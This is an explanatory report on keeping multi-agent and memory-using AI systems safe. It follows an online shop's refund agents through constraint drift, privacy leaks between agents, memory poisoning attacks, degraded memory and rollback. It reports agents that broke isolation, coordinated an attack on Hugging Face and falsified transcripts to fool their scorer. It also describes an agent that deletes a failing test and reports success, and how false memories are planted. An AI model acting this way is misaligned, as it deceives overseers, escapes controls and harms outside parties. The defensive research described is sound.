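Verified tokens show who granted an authority, but the rules attached to it can still weaken during a task. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call this constraint drift, which they define as "the loss of operational force of safety critical constraints" over a multi-agent trajectory. A constraint has operational force if it meets four conditions:

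- It is available when an agent acts.
- It is attached to the authority under which the agent proposes the action.
- Software or a person can check it against what the action would do.
- Someone can later reconstruct how it applied.

Constraint drift differs from goal drift because every agent may still be pursuing the right goal. In the lamp example, both payments agents were trying to follow the returns policy.

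Li and colleagues distinguish five modes of drift, which can overlap. Their examples come from coding agents, and the last column applies the same modes to the shop.

| Mode | Coding example | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Memory drift | "Do not delete outside auth" becomes "clean up irrelevant files" | The handover leaves out the clearance rule |
| Authority drift | Permission to inspect files becomes permission to edit live settings | Permission to refund one order becomes permission to refund any order |
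| Information-flow drift | A secret key ends up in a message between agents | The card agent receives the customer's medical reason for a return |
| Accountability drift | The log records a deletion but not who authorised it | The log records a $180 refund but not the approval |
| Utility-induced drift | An agent deletes a failing test and reports success | Agents rewarded for closing cases split refunds to avoid waiting for a manager |

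The loss of rules during compaction, described in the previous section, is an example of memory drift. Delegation creates more opportunities for drift because an agent can leave something out at each handover.

### Checking each action against the current rules

Li and colleagues' remedy, Constraint State Governance, stores the rules as signed records outside the agents' conversations. Each record contains the rule's scope, priority, expiry date and version, a test that software can run, and a hash of the original wording. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The system also keeps the current roles, remaining budgets, revoked permissions and labels on sensitive data.

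An agent that wants to take a critical action submits it with a reference to the rules it has been using, its capability and its evidence. The system then follows these steps:

1. **Effects.** It works out what the action would read, change, delete or disclose.
2. **Fresh state.** It checks that the agent's reference matches the current state. An agent working from an old handover fails here.
3. **Valid capability.** It checks that the capability belongs to this agent and task and that nobody has revoked it.
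4. **Scope.** It checks that the capability covers all the effects.
5. **Information flow.** It checks that any sensitive data may go where the action would send it.
6. **Rules.** It runs the test for every active rule.
7. **Evidence.** It checks that the evidence supports the action.
8. **Decision and log.** It carries out the action only if every check passes, and records the decision and the reason either way.

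Each log entry also changes a running fingerprint of the whole log:

r(t+1) = H( r(t) ‖ H(e(t)) )

*H* is the hash function, *e(t)* is the new entry, *r(t)* is the fingerprint so far, and ‖ joins two pieces of text. If someone changes an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match.

Suppose the card agent has refunded $200, and the credit agent, using the morning's handover, asks to refund $100. Step 2 rejects the request because the state has changed. The credit agent fetches the current state and tries again, and step 6 blocks the refund under the shop's $200 rule. This works only if the system deducts each refund from the budget when approving it. Li and colleagues' published procedure updates the log but doesn't include that deduction, so the shop would need to add the reservation step that Zhou and Zhang describe.

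Li and colleagues argue that no critical action can take place without passing all the checks under the current rules. As with LeanGuard, this holds only if every critical action goes through the procedure and the rules are encoded correctly. Cryptography can protect the signatures and the log, but it can't guarantee either condition. Step 1 is probably the weakest part, because software can't always predict what a command will do. Li and colleagues recommend sending actions with uncertain effects to a person or an isolated test environment.

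### What passes between agents unseen

The best evidence that agents pass each other too much information comes from *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a set of 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. In each, a coordinator agent works with a second agent on a task. The system receives private facts, typically 29, of which experts in the field judged about three necessary for the task. In one workflow examined in the paper, a scheduling agent sent the user an appointment confirmation with no unnecessary private details, but its message to another agent contained the patient's complete medical record.

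They ran the scenarios on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and obtained 4,979 usable traces. They counted a leak whenever an agent shared a private fact that the task didn't require. With delegation, leaks occurred in 27.2% of final answers, 46.7% of writes to shared memory and 68.8% of messages between agents. When a single agent did the whole task, 43.2% of final answers leaked. Delegation therefore reduced leaks in final answers, but private data leaked more often in the shared memory and messages that users don't see.

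In 41.7% of all traces, an internal channel leaked but the final answer was clean. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe this figure as the share of violations that an audit of final answers would miss. Such an audit would actually miss about 61% of the leaking traces, because only 68.9% of all traces leaked.

These leaks happen mostly because agents pass on more context than the task needs, not because of attacks. Messages between agents leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attacker and 66.3% of runs with a strong one. Most leaks never reached an outsider, but El Yagoubi and colleagues count them because data protection laws can require companies to limit internal sharing too, and because someone could steal the extra copies. A company that trusts its own agents and secures its logs might reasonably worry less.

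The models tested are now old, and their leak rates differed greatly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 28.1% of messages between agents and Mistral Large in 96.2%. Newer models may well do better, but asking agents to be careful is unlikely to be enough. In a separate test, an instruction to protect privacy cut leaks in final answers from 48% to 19%, but leaks in internal channels fell only from 31% to 29%.

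### Replaying the traces with more checks

Li and colleagues used the same traces to estimate how many leaks their approach could catch. They applied a simplified version that checks every recorded answer, message and memory write, removes forbidden facts and logs each decision. The table shows the share of traces with a leak in each place.

| Condition | Final answers | Messages between agents | Shared memory | Anywhere |
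|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 27.2% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.9% |
| Filter on final answers | 2.9% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
| Check on every recorded step | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 5.7% |

The output filter worked well on final answers but barely changed the total number of traces with leaks, because nearly every trace with a leak in its final answer also had one elsewhere.

Removing everything would stop leaks, so Li and colleagues also measured how much permitted information survived in the final answers. The strictest policy eliminated forbidden disclosures but kept none of the permitted facts. Policies that distinguished between individual facts kept all the permitted ones, with forbidden disclosures at 1.7%. An organization would get similar results only if it had an accurate list of what each agent needs. AgentLeak's experts had already written such lists for their scenarios.

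The replay can't show how agents would behave with the checks in place, because the traces were already complete. No agent had to continue without a fact that the check had removed, and none could ask for the fact again or reword it. It also didn't test delegated authority or the pressure to weaken rules for better results. The replay is good evidence that the leaks were detectable, but not that the full system works.

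In a small test of a similar idea, El Yagoubi and colleagues removed forbidden facts from messages and memory writes while agents worked through 120 scenarios. Internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. Task success also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly where the agents had a legitimate need to share data. In another 50 scenarios, a ban on sharing any sensitive data reduced task success to between 35% and 65%. So for the shop, limiting each handover to a short list of permitted facts seems much better than a ban. The card agent needs the order number, the amount and the approval, but not the customer's messages.

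### Objections to storing rules as state

Li and colleagues answer four objections to their approach, including that many important rules, such as "Be careful with this data", are too vague for software to check. They reply that only rules that decide whether a critical action may go ahead need an exact form, and that the rest can remain as written policy or be referred to a person. This reply is fair for refunds, where most of the rules are numerical, but weaker for a task such as negotiating with a supplier, where the most important instruction may be to avoid damaging the relationship.

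Haryanto's *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI* proposes a way to handle both kinds of rule. Like the goal check for the backlog, it divides the work between code and a language model, but the model reviews only actions that the code has passed. The model can therefore block an action or send it to a named person, but can't approve one that the code rejected. This limits the harm a bad judgement by the model can do, though Haryanto has not built or tested the design.

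Rules can also conflict. An auditor wants complete records, while a privacy rule may require the shop to delete them. Li and colleagues accept that their system can't settle such conflicts, but argue that it makes the choice explicit, because each rule has a priority and the log shows which rule decided the case. Their log reduces the conflict between auditing and privacy by storing fingerprints of the action and its evidence instead of the full text. But an auditor can't reconstruct a decision from fingerprints alone, so somebody still has to keep the originals for a while.

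Checking everything could also make agents slow and rigid, so Li and colleagues would reserve the full procedure for actions such as deleting files, delegating authority or sending data outside, and use lighter checks elsewhere. Their replay logged an average of only four decisions per trace, and a live system would also have to deal with agents waiting for one another. Every log entry changes the current state, so a busy shop that applied the procedure literally would keep rejecting agents for having slightly old information. It could avoid this by keeping a separate state for each customer.

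Li and colleagues acknowledge that the approach can miss side effects, that labels can be incomplete and that attackers can compromise tools. They claim only that once someone has chosen and encoded a rule, the system should keep it in force. Even this modest claim depends on every critical action going through the check.

### Agents that found their own way to communicate

An incident in July 2026 shows how that assumption can fail. While OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many agents at once, the agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

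About 1,200 of the agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and set up a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had not enabled communication between agents, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, so there was no official handover for anyone to check.

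The agents still delegated. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake, and they worked together on ways to fool the software that scored them. One agent became a coordinator, though nobody at OpenAI had given it authority over the others. While active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and other agents passed on parts of them. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents and found that 9 had received work that originated with the coordinator.

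A better record of the rules would probably not have prevented this. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined anyway, partly to help their peers. The rule against it was still in their context. The failure was in enforcement, because the agents could reach one another and the outside world despite OpenAI's restrictions.

The incident also shows why agents should not control the records of their own actions. Many had the goal of altering their transcripts to fool the scorer, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained successful falsification, all of it small-scale. A chain of fingerprints reveals changes made to an entry after the system stores it, but not whether the entry was false from the start. The software that carries out an action should therefore write the log.

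The three investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse the records. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes their admission that they might not have noticed if the model had lied to them. The exact counts are therefore less certain than the main finding that many agents communicated and coordinated when they should not have been able to.

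OpenAI has said that it will restrict internet access, isolate agents more strictly and monitor their reasoning more closely. The shop's agents are far less capable of breaking out, but the shop still need not trust them to communicate only through approved handovers. If both refund tools check the same $200 budget before paying, the limit holds however the agents coordinate. The shop can also pause any two agents that message each other when they have no reason to communicate.

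## Long-lived memory: what may be stored, trusted and acted on

In March, a customer's new juicer catches fire. The shop's manager tells the refund assistant that this $140 claim needs no further approval. The assistant, which now remembers customers, saves the note "This customer needs no approval." In June, the same customer asks for a refund on a $180 coffee machine. The assistant finds its note and marks the refund as exempt from approval. The refund tool accepts exemptions from the assistant, so it pays her.

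An input guardrail would find nothing wrong with the June request, because the customer is honest and may well be owed the money. A judge that read the whole June conversation would see only an assistant applying an exemption it had on file. The mistake that let the payment through happened in March, in an episode that had already ended. Premise 3 of the argument for checking each exchange was that nothing from one episode shapes a later one, but the March note shaped what the assistant did in June.

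### Six properties of a stored item

Ding and colleagues describe every stored item by six properties. A designer can ask about each one, and the March note does badly on all six.

| Property | Question | The March note |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who or what permits this item to influence an action? | The manager, for one claim, but the note doesn't name her |
| Scope | Which users, tasks, tools and periods does it cover? | It should cover one order, but it covers everything the customer buys |
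| Mutability | Can someone revise, replace or lock it, and does it fade with age? | No rule, so it stays as it is |
| Provenance | Which source, date and changes produced it? | The assistant shortened the manager's message and kept no link to it |
| Recoverability | Can the shop trace and undo the decisions it caused? | No record of which refunds relied on it |
| Actionability | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act? | The assistant stored it like a fact and used it as a permission |

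Actionability determines how much the other five matter. If a note wrongly records that a customer prefers email, she gets an unwanted email. A note that waives a control can cost the shop money every time the assistant reads it, so it needs a clear source, a narrow scope and a way to undo it. Ding and colleagues observe that current systems usually store a passing remark the same way as a procedure the agent can run.

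They write a stored item as a record with eight fields:

s = ⟨v, a, c, m, p, r, k, τ⟩

Here *v* is the remembered content, *a* its authority, *c* its scope, *m* its mutability, *p* its provenance, *r* the link to decisions it influenced, *k* its kind (its actionability) and τ the time. Most memory systems represent only *v* explicitly. A full record of the manager's decision might look like this:

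```
content:     no further approval needed for the juicer refund
authority:   shop manager
scope:       this customer, order 1874, up to $140
may change:  only the manager can replace or withdraw it
source:      manager's message, 12 March, kept word for word
used for:    refund 5521
kind:        permission
saved:       12 March, 10:42
```

With this record, a few lines of code could have stopped the June refund by comparing two order numbers.

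Of the 435 works in the survey, 160 deal with mutability but only 72 with authority, the least covered of the six. This suggests that a shop buying a memory system should ask about authority, because the system's designers may not have considered it. However, the survey counts research papers, so it doesn't show how commercial products behave.

### Five rules for changing what is stored

Ding and colleagues also propose five invariants, which are conditions that should remain true however the agent saves, summarises or updates its memory:

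- **Authority monotonicity.** An item may influence an action only under a current authority that nobody has revoked. Its authority may shrink over time but never silently grow.
- **Scope non-expansion.** No change may silently make an item apply to more people, tasks or tools.
- **Deletion propagation.** Deleting an item also removes it from summaries, search indexes and other copies.
- **Provenance preservation.** A summary may shorten an item but must keep enough of its history for someone to verify and correct it.
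- **Rollback traceability.** Every action keeps a link to the items that justified it.

An agent that forgets everything between tasks automatically satisfies all five. The refund assistant broke three of them when it saved the March note. It widened the scope by dropping the order number, and increased the authority by turning approval of one claim into a standing exemption. It also discarded the manager's message, so nobody reading the note in June can tell that either change occurred. The remaining two would matter once the shop discovered the mistake and had to find every copy of the note and every refund that relied on it.

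Some of the invariants are much easier to enforce than others. Software can check an expiry date or an order number, but deciding whether a one-line summary covers more than the paragraph it replaced takes judgement. The language model making that judgement may be the same one that wrote the summary.

### Notes that go out of date

The March note was wrong from the start, but a correct note can also go out of date. Suppose the assistant has saved that a customer lives ten minutes from the shop. In May, while asking about a toaster, she mentions her new job abroad. She doesn't refer to the earlier note, and the two statements share no words.

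*STALE* (2026) is a benchmark for this situation. It tests whether an agent can recognise that a new observation has invalidated an old fact, whereas most earlier memory tests measure whether it can recover one. Ding and colleagues report that agents frequently acted on obsolete information in a benchmark of this kind.

Other notes may depend on the outdated one. The assistant may have concluded from the customer's address that she returns items in person, and therefore that her open claim needs no courier label. *PACMI* (2026) tests such chains in 100 cases. In each case, one memory supports a second, which the agent then used for a third. New evidence undermines the first memory, and the system must identify the two that depend on it. Each case also contains a related memory that is still valid, one that is only similar in wording and one that is irrelevant, so a system can't do well by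 discarding every memory that looks related. Some of the 300 questions are about the past, because a shop may still need to know where the customer lived in April.

An agent can also become less cautious over time. Ding and colleagues cite research in which routine interactions gradually made an agent less likely to ask for confirmation and expanded the actions it would take. In the shop, the manager might approve five of a customer's claims in a row, and the assistant might save the lesson that she always approves them.

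### When memory makes an agent worse

After each task, many agents use a language model to merge the new experience into a store of general lessons. This process, called consolidation, resembles the compaction that shortens a long transcript, but the lessons carry over to later tasks, and the model rewrites them repeatedly.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this rewriting in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, using 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 without memory. It then built up a memory from correct solutions to these puzzles, updating it after each one. After repeated rounds, it solved only about 54% of them with the memory's help. When it built the memory from all the solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle, so the damage came from the repeated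 rewriting and not from the solutions themselves.

Because nineteen puzzles is a small sample, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles that the model could solve at least once in ten attempts without memory. The model's average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten rounds. After the tenth round, it failed 13 of the 33 puzzles in all ten attempts.

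They also gave coding agents full control over their own memory, including correcting and deleting entries. The table shows accuracy on a similar stream of puzzles.

| Model | Without memory | Best with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Memory helped all four models at first, but each then lost much or all of the gain. Zhang and colleagues say all four fell to their no-memory level or below, but Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above its own. Memory was still worth keeping for that model after 400 steps, though it helped less than it had earlier.

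They trace the decline to three kinds of mistake. The models grouped unrelated problems, drew lessons that fitted only the examples they had encountered, and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. The March note is an example of a dropped condition, since "this claim" became "this customer".

A simple alternative is to keep the original records and let the agent reread them. In most of the tests, this did about as well as consolidation. When agents could choose between keeping a record and summarising it, they mostly kept it, and they were about twice as accurate as agents that had to summarise every time. But the records keep growing, and the agent can't read them all before each task. To deal with this, a shop could save short notes and link each one to the message it came from.

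These tests used puzzles and simulated environments, where memory holds lessons about how to do a task. A refund assistant mostly stores facts about customers, which may survive rewriting better. The shop should still check whether its assistant handles claims better with memory than without. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that many benchmarks test only whether an agent can recall its history, and an agent could pass such a test even as its decisions get worse.

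### Leakage between customers

A memory that serves many people can also apply one person's information to another. Ding and colleagues describe two ways ordinary maintenance can cause this. A summary can merge notes about different people into a single note that covers them all, and software that links related notes can lead a search from one person's record into another's. For example, the assistant might link two claims from the same apartment building and tell one customer about her neighbour's stolen parcel.

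Standard tests would not reveal this. They check whether the search returned the right content, so a correct fact from someone else's file counts as a success. Few studies seem to have measured how often it happens. The nearest evidence is AgentLeak's result for shared memory, but its agents were working together on a single task.

The safest design is a separate memory store for each customer. The software selects the store from her login, and the model can't switch to another. The shop would then lose some general knowledge, such as a pattern of overheating in one batch of juicers. An employee could review such patterns and add them to a common store without the customers' details.

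### Planting a false memory

Memory poisoning means getting false or hostile content into an agent's memory so that it affects later behaviour. It doesn't require direct access to the memory. For example, the customer could have claimed a nonexistent exemption in March, and the assistant could have saved the same note. An attacker who manipulates only the current conversation has to succeed each time, but one false note can keep affecting the assistant's behaviour for months.

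How easy it is to poison an agent's memory depends heavily on what the memory already contains. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers hospital staff's questions about patients and uses one memory shared by all the staff. They started from MINJA, an attack that ordinary users can carry out just by sending queries. Its developers had reported that, under idealised conditions, it injected false entries more than 95% of the time and changed later answers more than 70% of the time on most datasets. Sunil and colleagues tried 50 variants, all meant to make the agent return the wrong patient's records.

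| Memory before the attack | Memories retrieved per question | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six genuine entries | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six genuine entries | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six genuine entries | 10 | 38% | 27% |

The agent retrieves the entries whose wording is closest to the question. Two of the six genuine entries concerned the same patient, and they often displaced the false one when the agent retrieved only three entries. Retrieving more made room for the false one. In the last two rows, the attack also used four messages instead of two, but that change alone had no significant effect.

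Sunil and colleagues seem too optimistic in inferring that the attack would be very hard in a real hospital system with millions of records. If the search favours entries about the person in the question, the attack's difficulty depends on how many genuine entries the system holds about that person, and a new customer has none. The study also used only one pair of patients, so the direction of the changes is more informative than the exact percentages.

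### Memory policies and exposure

An agent's policy for saving and loading notes also affects how often it stores and acts on false content. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, running on the same model, gpt-oss-120b. In 3,240 test cases, the researchers put false content into material that agents read in ordinary work, such as web pages, emails and files. OpenClaw saved the false content in 34.3% of cases and, in a later session, acted on 17.4% of what it had saved. Hermes saved it in 66.7% of cases and later acted on 64.7% of what it had saved. The overall attack success rate, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results, was about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

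Hermes saves information more freely than OpenClaw and loads its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it. Dash and colleagues argue that the settings that help an agent with long tasks also make it easier to poison. The difference in exposure to poisoning is large, but the study compared only two agents, which may differ in other relevant ways. It also did not measure how much Hermes gained from its freer policy. An operator can't tell from these results whether the extra usefulness is worth the risk.

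Many agents save nearly everything. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested five memory designs with four models acting as office assistants that read email and calendar invitations. The attacker could only send messages to the user, yet about 98% of the false content reached memory, and about 60% of the attacks later changed the agent's behaviour. The least vulnerable design stored past attempts as examples to learn from instead of as facts, but 28% to 63% of attacks still changed the agent's behaviour, depending on the model.

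Guards that look for planted instructions offer limited protection, because a false memory need not look like an instruction. Torres and colleagues found that a detector built on GPT-5.4-mini caught 85% of attacks worded as commands but only 6% of those worded as ordinary information. The best detector that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84.4% of attacks with recognisable signs and 42.5% of those without, and adapting it to memory attacks did not help. No detector can tell from wording alone whether a stored claim is true, such as a claim that a customer has an exemption.

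### Harm that no single note contains

Checking each new note also has the same weakness as checking each of a planning agent's tool calls. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,227 cases of three types. In direct cases, one note is openly harmful. In split cases, the attacker spreads the content over several notes, each plausible on its own. In dormant cases, a note has no effect until a particular situation arises. The March note is like a dormant case because it has no effect until the customer claims more than $100.

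The table shows how often the planted memory produced the attacker's intended answer, and how accurate the agents were when there was no attack.

| Defence | Direct | Split | Dormant | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Consistency check at writing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| Language-model judge at writing | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
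| Source reliability at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Several defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

The consistency check removed about 89% of the successful direct attacks, 64% of the dormant ones and 56% of the split ones. Dormant attacks still succeeded most often after the check, partly because they had the highest success rate without it.

A split attack works only if the agent retrieves the pieces together. When it did, the attack succeeded 83.6% of the time, even when memories were checked as they were written. Ranking memories by the reliability of their source helped a lot against split attacks but little against the others, probably because losing one piece can be enough to stop a split attack, whereas a direct or dormant attack needs the agent to retrieve only one note.

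The accuracy column shows little loss from these defences, but it measures only whether agents could still complete the benchmark's own tasks. It would not change if a filter discarded a genuine note that none of those tasks required. Gao and colleagues also found that false content from tools or other agents did more damage than false content from users. The remembering assistant should therefore be at least as careful with a supplier's file as with a customer's message.

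### Checking a note before saving it

The best time to check where a note came from is when it is written, because the original message is still available. The check can be slow, since nobody is waiting for the note. Ding and colleagues suggest quarantining new items until a check has confirmed their authority and source. Only 87 of the works they surveyed touch on validation, compared with 200 on writing and 269 on retrieval.

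One of the saving policies from Torres and colleagues shows how such a check can work. A language model scores a proposed memory from 0 to 1 on four questions, and ordinary code combines the scores:

usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust
risk = type × (1 − origin)
save the memory if usefulness > 0.4 and risk < 0.6

The type score is 1 for an instruction and 0 for a plain fact. The origin score is 1 for the agent's own user, 0.5 for a client's email and 0.2 for an untrusted email. Suppose the March note came from the customer, and the model scores her message as a client's email. Because the note is an instruction, its risk is 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, which is below the limit. If the note scores 1 for utility and 0.5 for trust, its usefulness is 0.8, and the policy saves it. Even with a trust score of 0, its usefulness would be 0.6, which is still enough.

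Their strictest policy would probably reject the note. One of its seven scores measures whether the content could change the agent's behaviour in a harmful way, and a bad result on that score alone is enough for rejection. The policy let in an average of 15% of the attacks with three of the four models, but 77% with the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B. The policy might also reject a genuine exemption from the manager, because that too is meant to change what the assistant does.

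Sunil and colleagues' results show that a memory filter can be far too strict or far too lenient. Their filter stored only entries to which it gave a high trust score. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 entries it considered, so the agent stored no new memories. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 entries with a perfect score, and 54 of those were poisoned. The scores seem to have measured the model's confidence, which is little help in detecting a well-written false claim.

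No check made when a memory is written can account for what happens later. Nobody knew about the coffee machine in March, and a correct note of a customer's address may be wrong by May.

### Checking a note before using it

A check at retrieval can use the current request as well as the note. It can compare the order numbers, check the date and detect when a newer message contradicts an older one. Torres and colleagues built a screen that discards a memory if it is irrelevant to the request, conflicts with trusted information, or contains instructions or unverifiable claims from an untrusted source.

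Combined with the strictest saving policy, the screen reduced the overall success of attacks to below 12% on average with three of the models and to 20% with Llama. The saving policy had let most attacks through with Llama, so the screen clearly accounted for much of the reduction there. Answers were scored out of 1 on how closely they matched the expected ones, and the defences generally lowered this score by at most 0.04 for the memory design examined most closely. This is a small drop, but the test covered one simulated working week, too short for many notes to become outdated or for the loss of an old one to matter. The attackers also did not try to adapt to the defence, and Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition.

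A check at retrieval may repeat mistakes made when the entry was written. In Sunil and colleagues' Gemini run, a screen based on the stored trust scores would have removed none of the 54 poisoned entries, because each had a perfect score. Their design also reduces an entry's trust as it ages. That would weaken the March note by June, but it would also weaken a two-year-old note that a customer is deaf and needs replies in writing. The shop should set different expiry rules for different kinds of note, because a delivery address is more likely than a disability to change over time.

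Attacks split across several notes remain difficult to catch if the screen examines stored notes one at a time. The screen would need to check the retrieved notes as a group, and it could still approve a set of false notes that agree with one another.

### Checking what authorises the action

Checks at writing and retrieval both try to decide whether a note is trustworthy. A check at the point of action can avoid that question by refusing to accept any note as authority. In the shop, the refund tool would no longer let the assistant declare an exemption, and would apply a rule like this:

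```
for a refund over $100:
  look up this order in the manager's approval system
  if there is a current approval for at least this amount, continue
  otherwise, ask the manager
ignore the assistant's notes when deciding
```

This check stops the June refund however the note arose, whether the assistant shortened the manager's message, attached it to the wrong customer or believed a lie, and even if the false exemption was split across several notes. The check also deletes nothing from memory, so the assistant can still read its note and ask the manager whether the exemption from March applies to the coffee machine.

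The drawback is that the manager has to answer, and the repeated questions will waste her time if she often waives approval for the same reliable customers. She could instead sign a standing exemption with a limit and an expiry date, which would belong in the approved record with the shop's other rules. The assistant could mention the exemption in its notes but could not use them to create or extend it.

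An action check works only if the shop can consult something more reliable than the note. Refunds up to $100 need no approval, so a false note that a customer's lamp arrived broken could cost the shop $80. The $200 monthly limit caps such losses, and the tool could also require a photograph or a delivery report from outside the assistant's memory. Checks on the refund tool can't stop the assistant from revealing a neighbour's claim in a reply, because replies don't go through that tool.

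For the shop, the most valuable change is to keep permissions out of the notes and have the refund tool check them elsewhere. Storing each customer's notes separately would prevent most of the leakage. With both changes, the remaining notes are mainly preferences, product details and open cases. A mistake in one of these can do only limited harm, so a fairly permissive filter on what gets saved should be adequate. An office assistant that sends email for its user has a harder problem, because it often has no official record that shows whether a colleague's address has changed. It therefore depends much more on checking notes when it saves and retrieves them, and on asking its user before it sends anything confidential to a new address.

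## Undoing changes: deletion, rollback and agents that rewrite themselves

In August, the shop's manager finds the March note, "This customer needs no approval", and deletes it. By then the assistant has copied the exemption into a summary of the customer's file and concluded from her claims that regular customers don't need approval. It has also paid her $180 for the coffee machine and $150 for a blender without asking anyone. The next time she makes a claim, the assistant will find the summary and skip approval again.

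Detecting the bad note took one search, but to repair the damage, the shop has to find everything that came from the note, replace what it still needs and decide what to do about the money. Researchers have paid much less attention to this work than to storing and retrieving memories. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed, 127 deal with updating stored state, 66 with forgetting it and only 27 with rollback, which means restoring an earlier state and undoing what came from the later one.

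### Finding everything that came from a note

Deletion propagation is the rule that deleting an item must also apply to its copies. A deleted fact can survive in summaries, search indexes, raw logs, cached prompts, shared memories and learned procedures. Some memory systems don't delete old notes at all but rank them lower, and Ding and colleagues point out that the right query can still retrieve them. Even in ChatGPT, deleting saved memories, chats and files takes separate operations, according to the public documentation they reviewed.

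Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, treat memory as a network in which a link from one item to another means that the first helped produce the second. If *F* is the set of items that are now invalid, the affected set is:

C(F) = F plus everything reachable from F along these links

Links that only record similarity don't count. Two notes about juicers may sit close together in a search index although neither came from the other. The repair then has five steps:

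1. Trace the affected set.
2. Withdraw all of it at once, so that the agent can't use a bad item while the repair is under way.
3. Decide for each derived item whether the software can recalculate it, rewrite it from sources that are still valid, or retrain it. Otherwise it stays out.
4. Repair the items in order, so that nothing is rebuilt from a part that is still broken.
5. Test each new version and return only those that pass.

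In the shop, the software would withdraw the customer's summary and write a new one from her original messages. It would not restore the lesson about regular customers, because nothing else supports it.

Repairing everything may cost more than it is worth. Zhao and colleagues give each item *i* a value *w* and a repair cost *c*, and choose the set *S* that maximises:

Σ (w_i − λc_i), summed over the items in S

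Here λ sets how much cost matters. If an item in *S* needs another repaired item, *S* must contain that item too. The paper proves that a minimum cut, a standard calculation on networks, always finds the best set.

They also tested six existing memory systems that don't trace derived items. After a deletion, correction or change of software, between 70% and 94% of the affected items were still available to the agent, and 92% to 99.7% of later actions used invalid information. The rate for later actions was 100% when nobody updated the memory at all, so the test seems to have counted only actions that depended on the affected items, which makes the second range look worse than it is.

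With the full procedure, both rates fell to zero, which follows from the design, since withdrawing the affected set removes every bad item if the record of what came from what is complete. The repair results are more informative. Depending on the test, the procedure restored between 5% and 45% of the items it considered repairable, using 57% to 76% of the resources needed to attempt them all. Zhao and colleagues estimate that after deletions in one benchmark, tasks lost 1.60 points with repair and 1.96 when the system withdrew everything and repaired nothing. They calculated these losses from the missing and outdated items instead of measuring finished tasks. Still, the gap is small enough that a shop could reasonably withdraw everything and let the assistant start that customer's file again.

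The complete record is the harder condition to meet. The March note had no link to the manager's message, and Ding and colleagues warn that merging several sources into one summary destroys the links that a repair would follow. Without those links, the shop's safest course is to discard every summary and lesson written since 12 March and rebuild them from the original messages.

That works only if the shop has kept the originals, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that some systems can't lawfully or safely keep complete records. It recommends shorter retention periods or not collecting certain details. It also recommends testing deletion separately from task performance, because an agent can complete a task while a deleted fact still shapes its answer. After deleting the note, the shop could give a copy of the assistant a $150 claim from the same customer and check whether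 it asks the manager.

### Restoring a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state. If the shop had saved the assistant's memory on 11 March, restoring that copy would remove the note, the summary and the lesson together, with no need to trace anything. It would also erase five months of correct notes about every other customer. Both refunds would stay paid, because a checkpoint covers only the agent's side of a transaction.

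Restoring an agent to an earlier state can make it repeat a payment. The restored agent writes its request again, often with a new identifier, so the bank doesn't recognise it as a retry. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated bank by restoring an agent to just before a payment it had already made. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten runs without one.

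The test used one model and put the checkpoint where it would do the most harm, so it does not show how often this happens in practice. But Zheng and colleagues also found reports of repeated tool calls or related problems in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, and none of them guarantees that an action will run only once.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also restore its permissions. An agent that has already used a single-use approval may get it back, with no record of having used it. Both attempts to reuse an approval succeeded when the service checked only whether the approval was genuine, but a service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every attempt.

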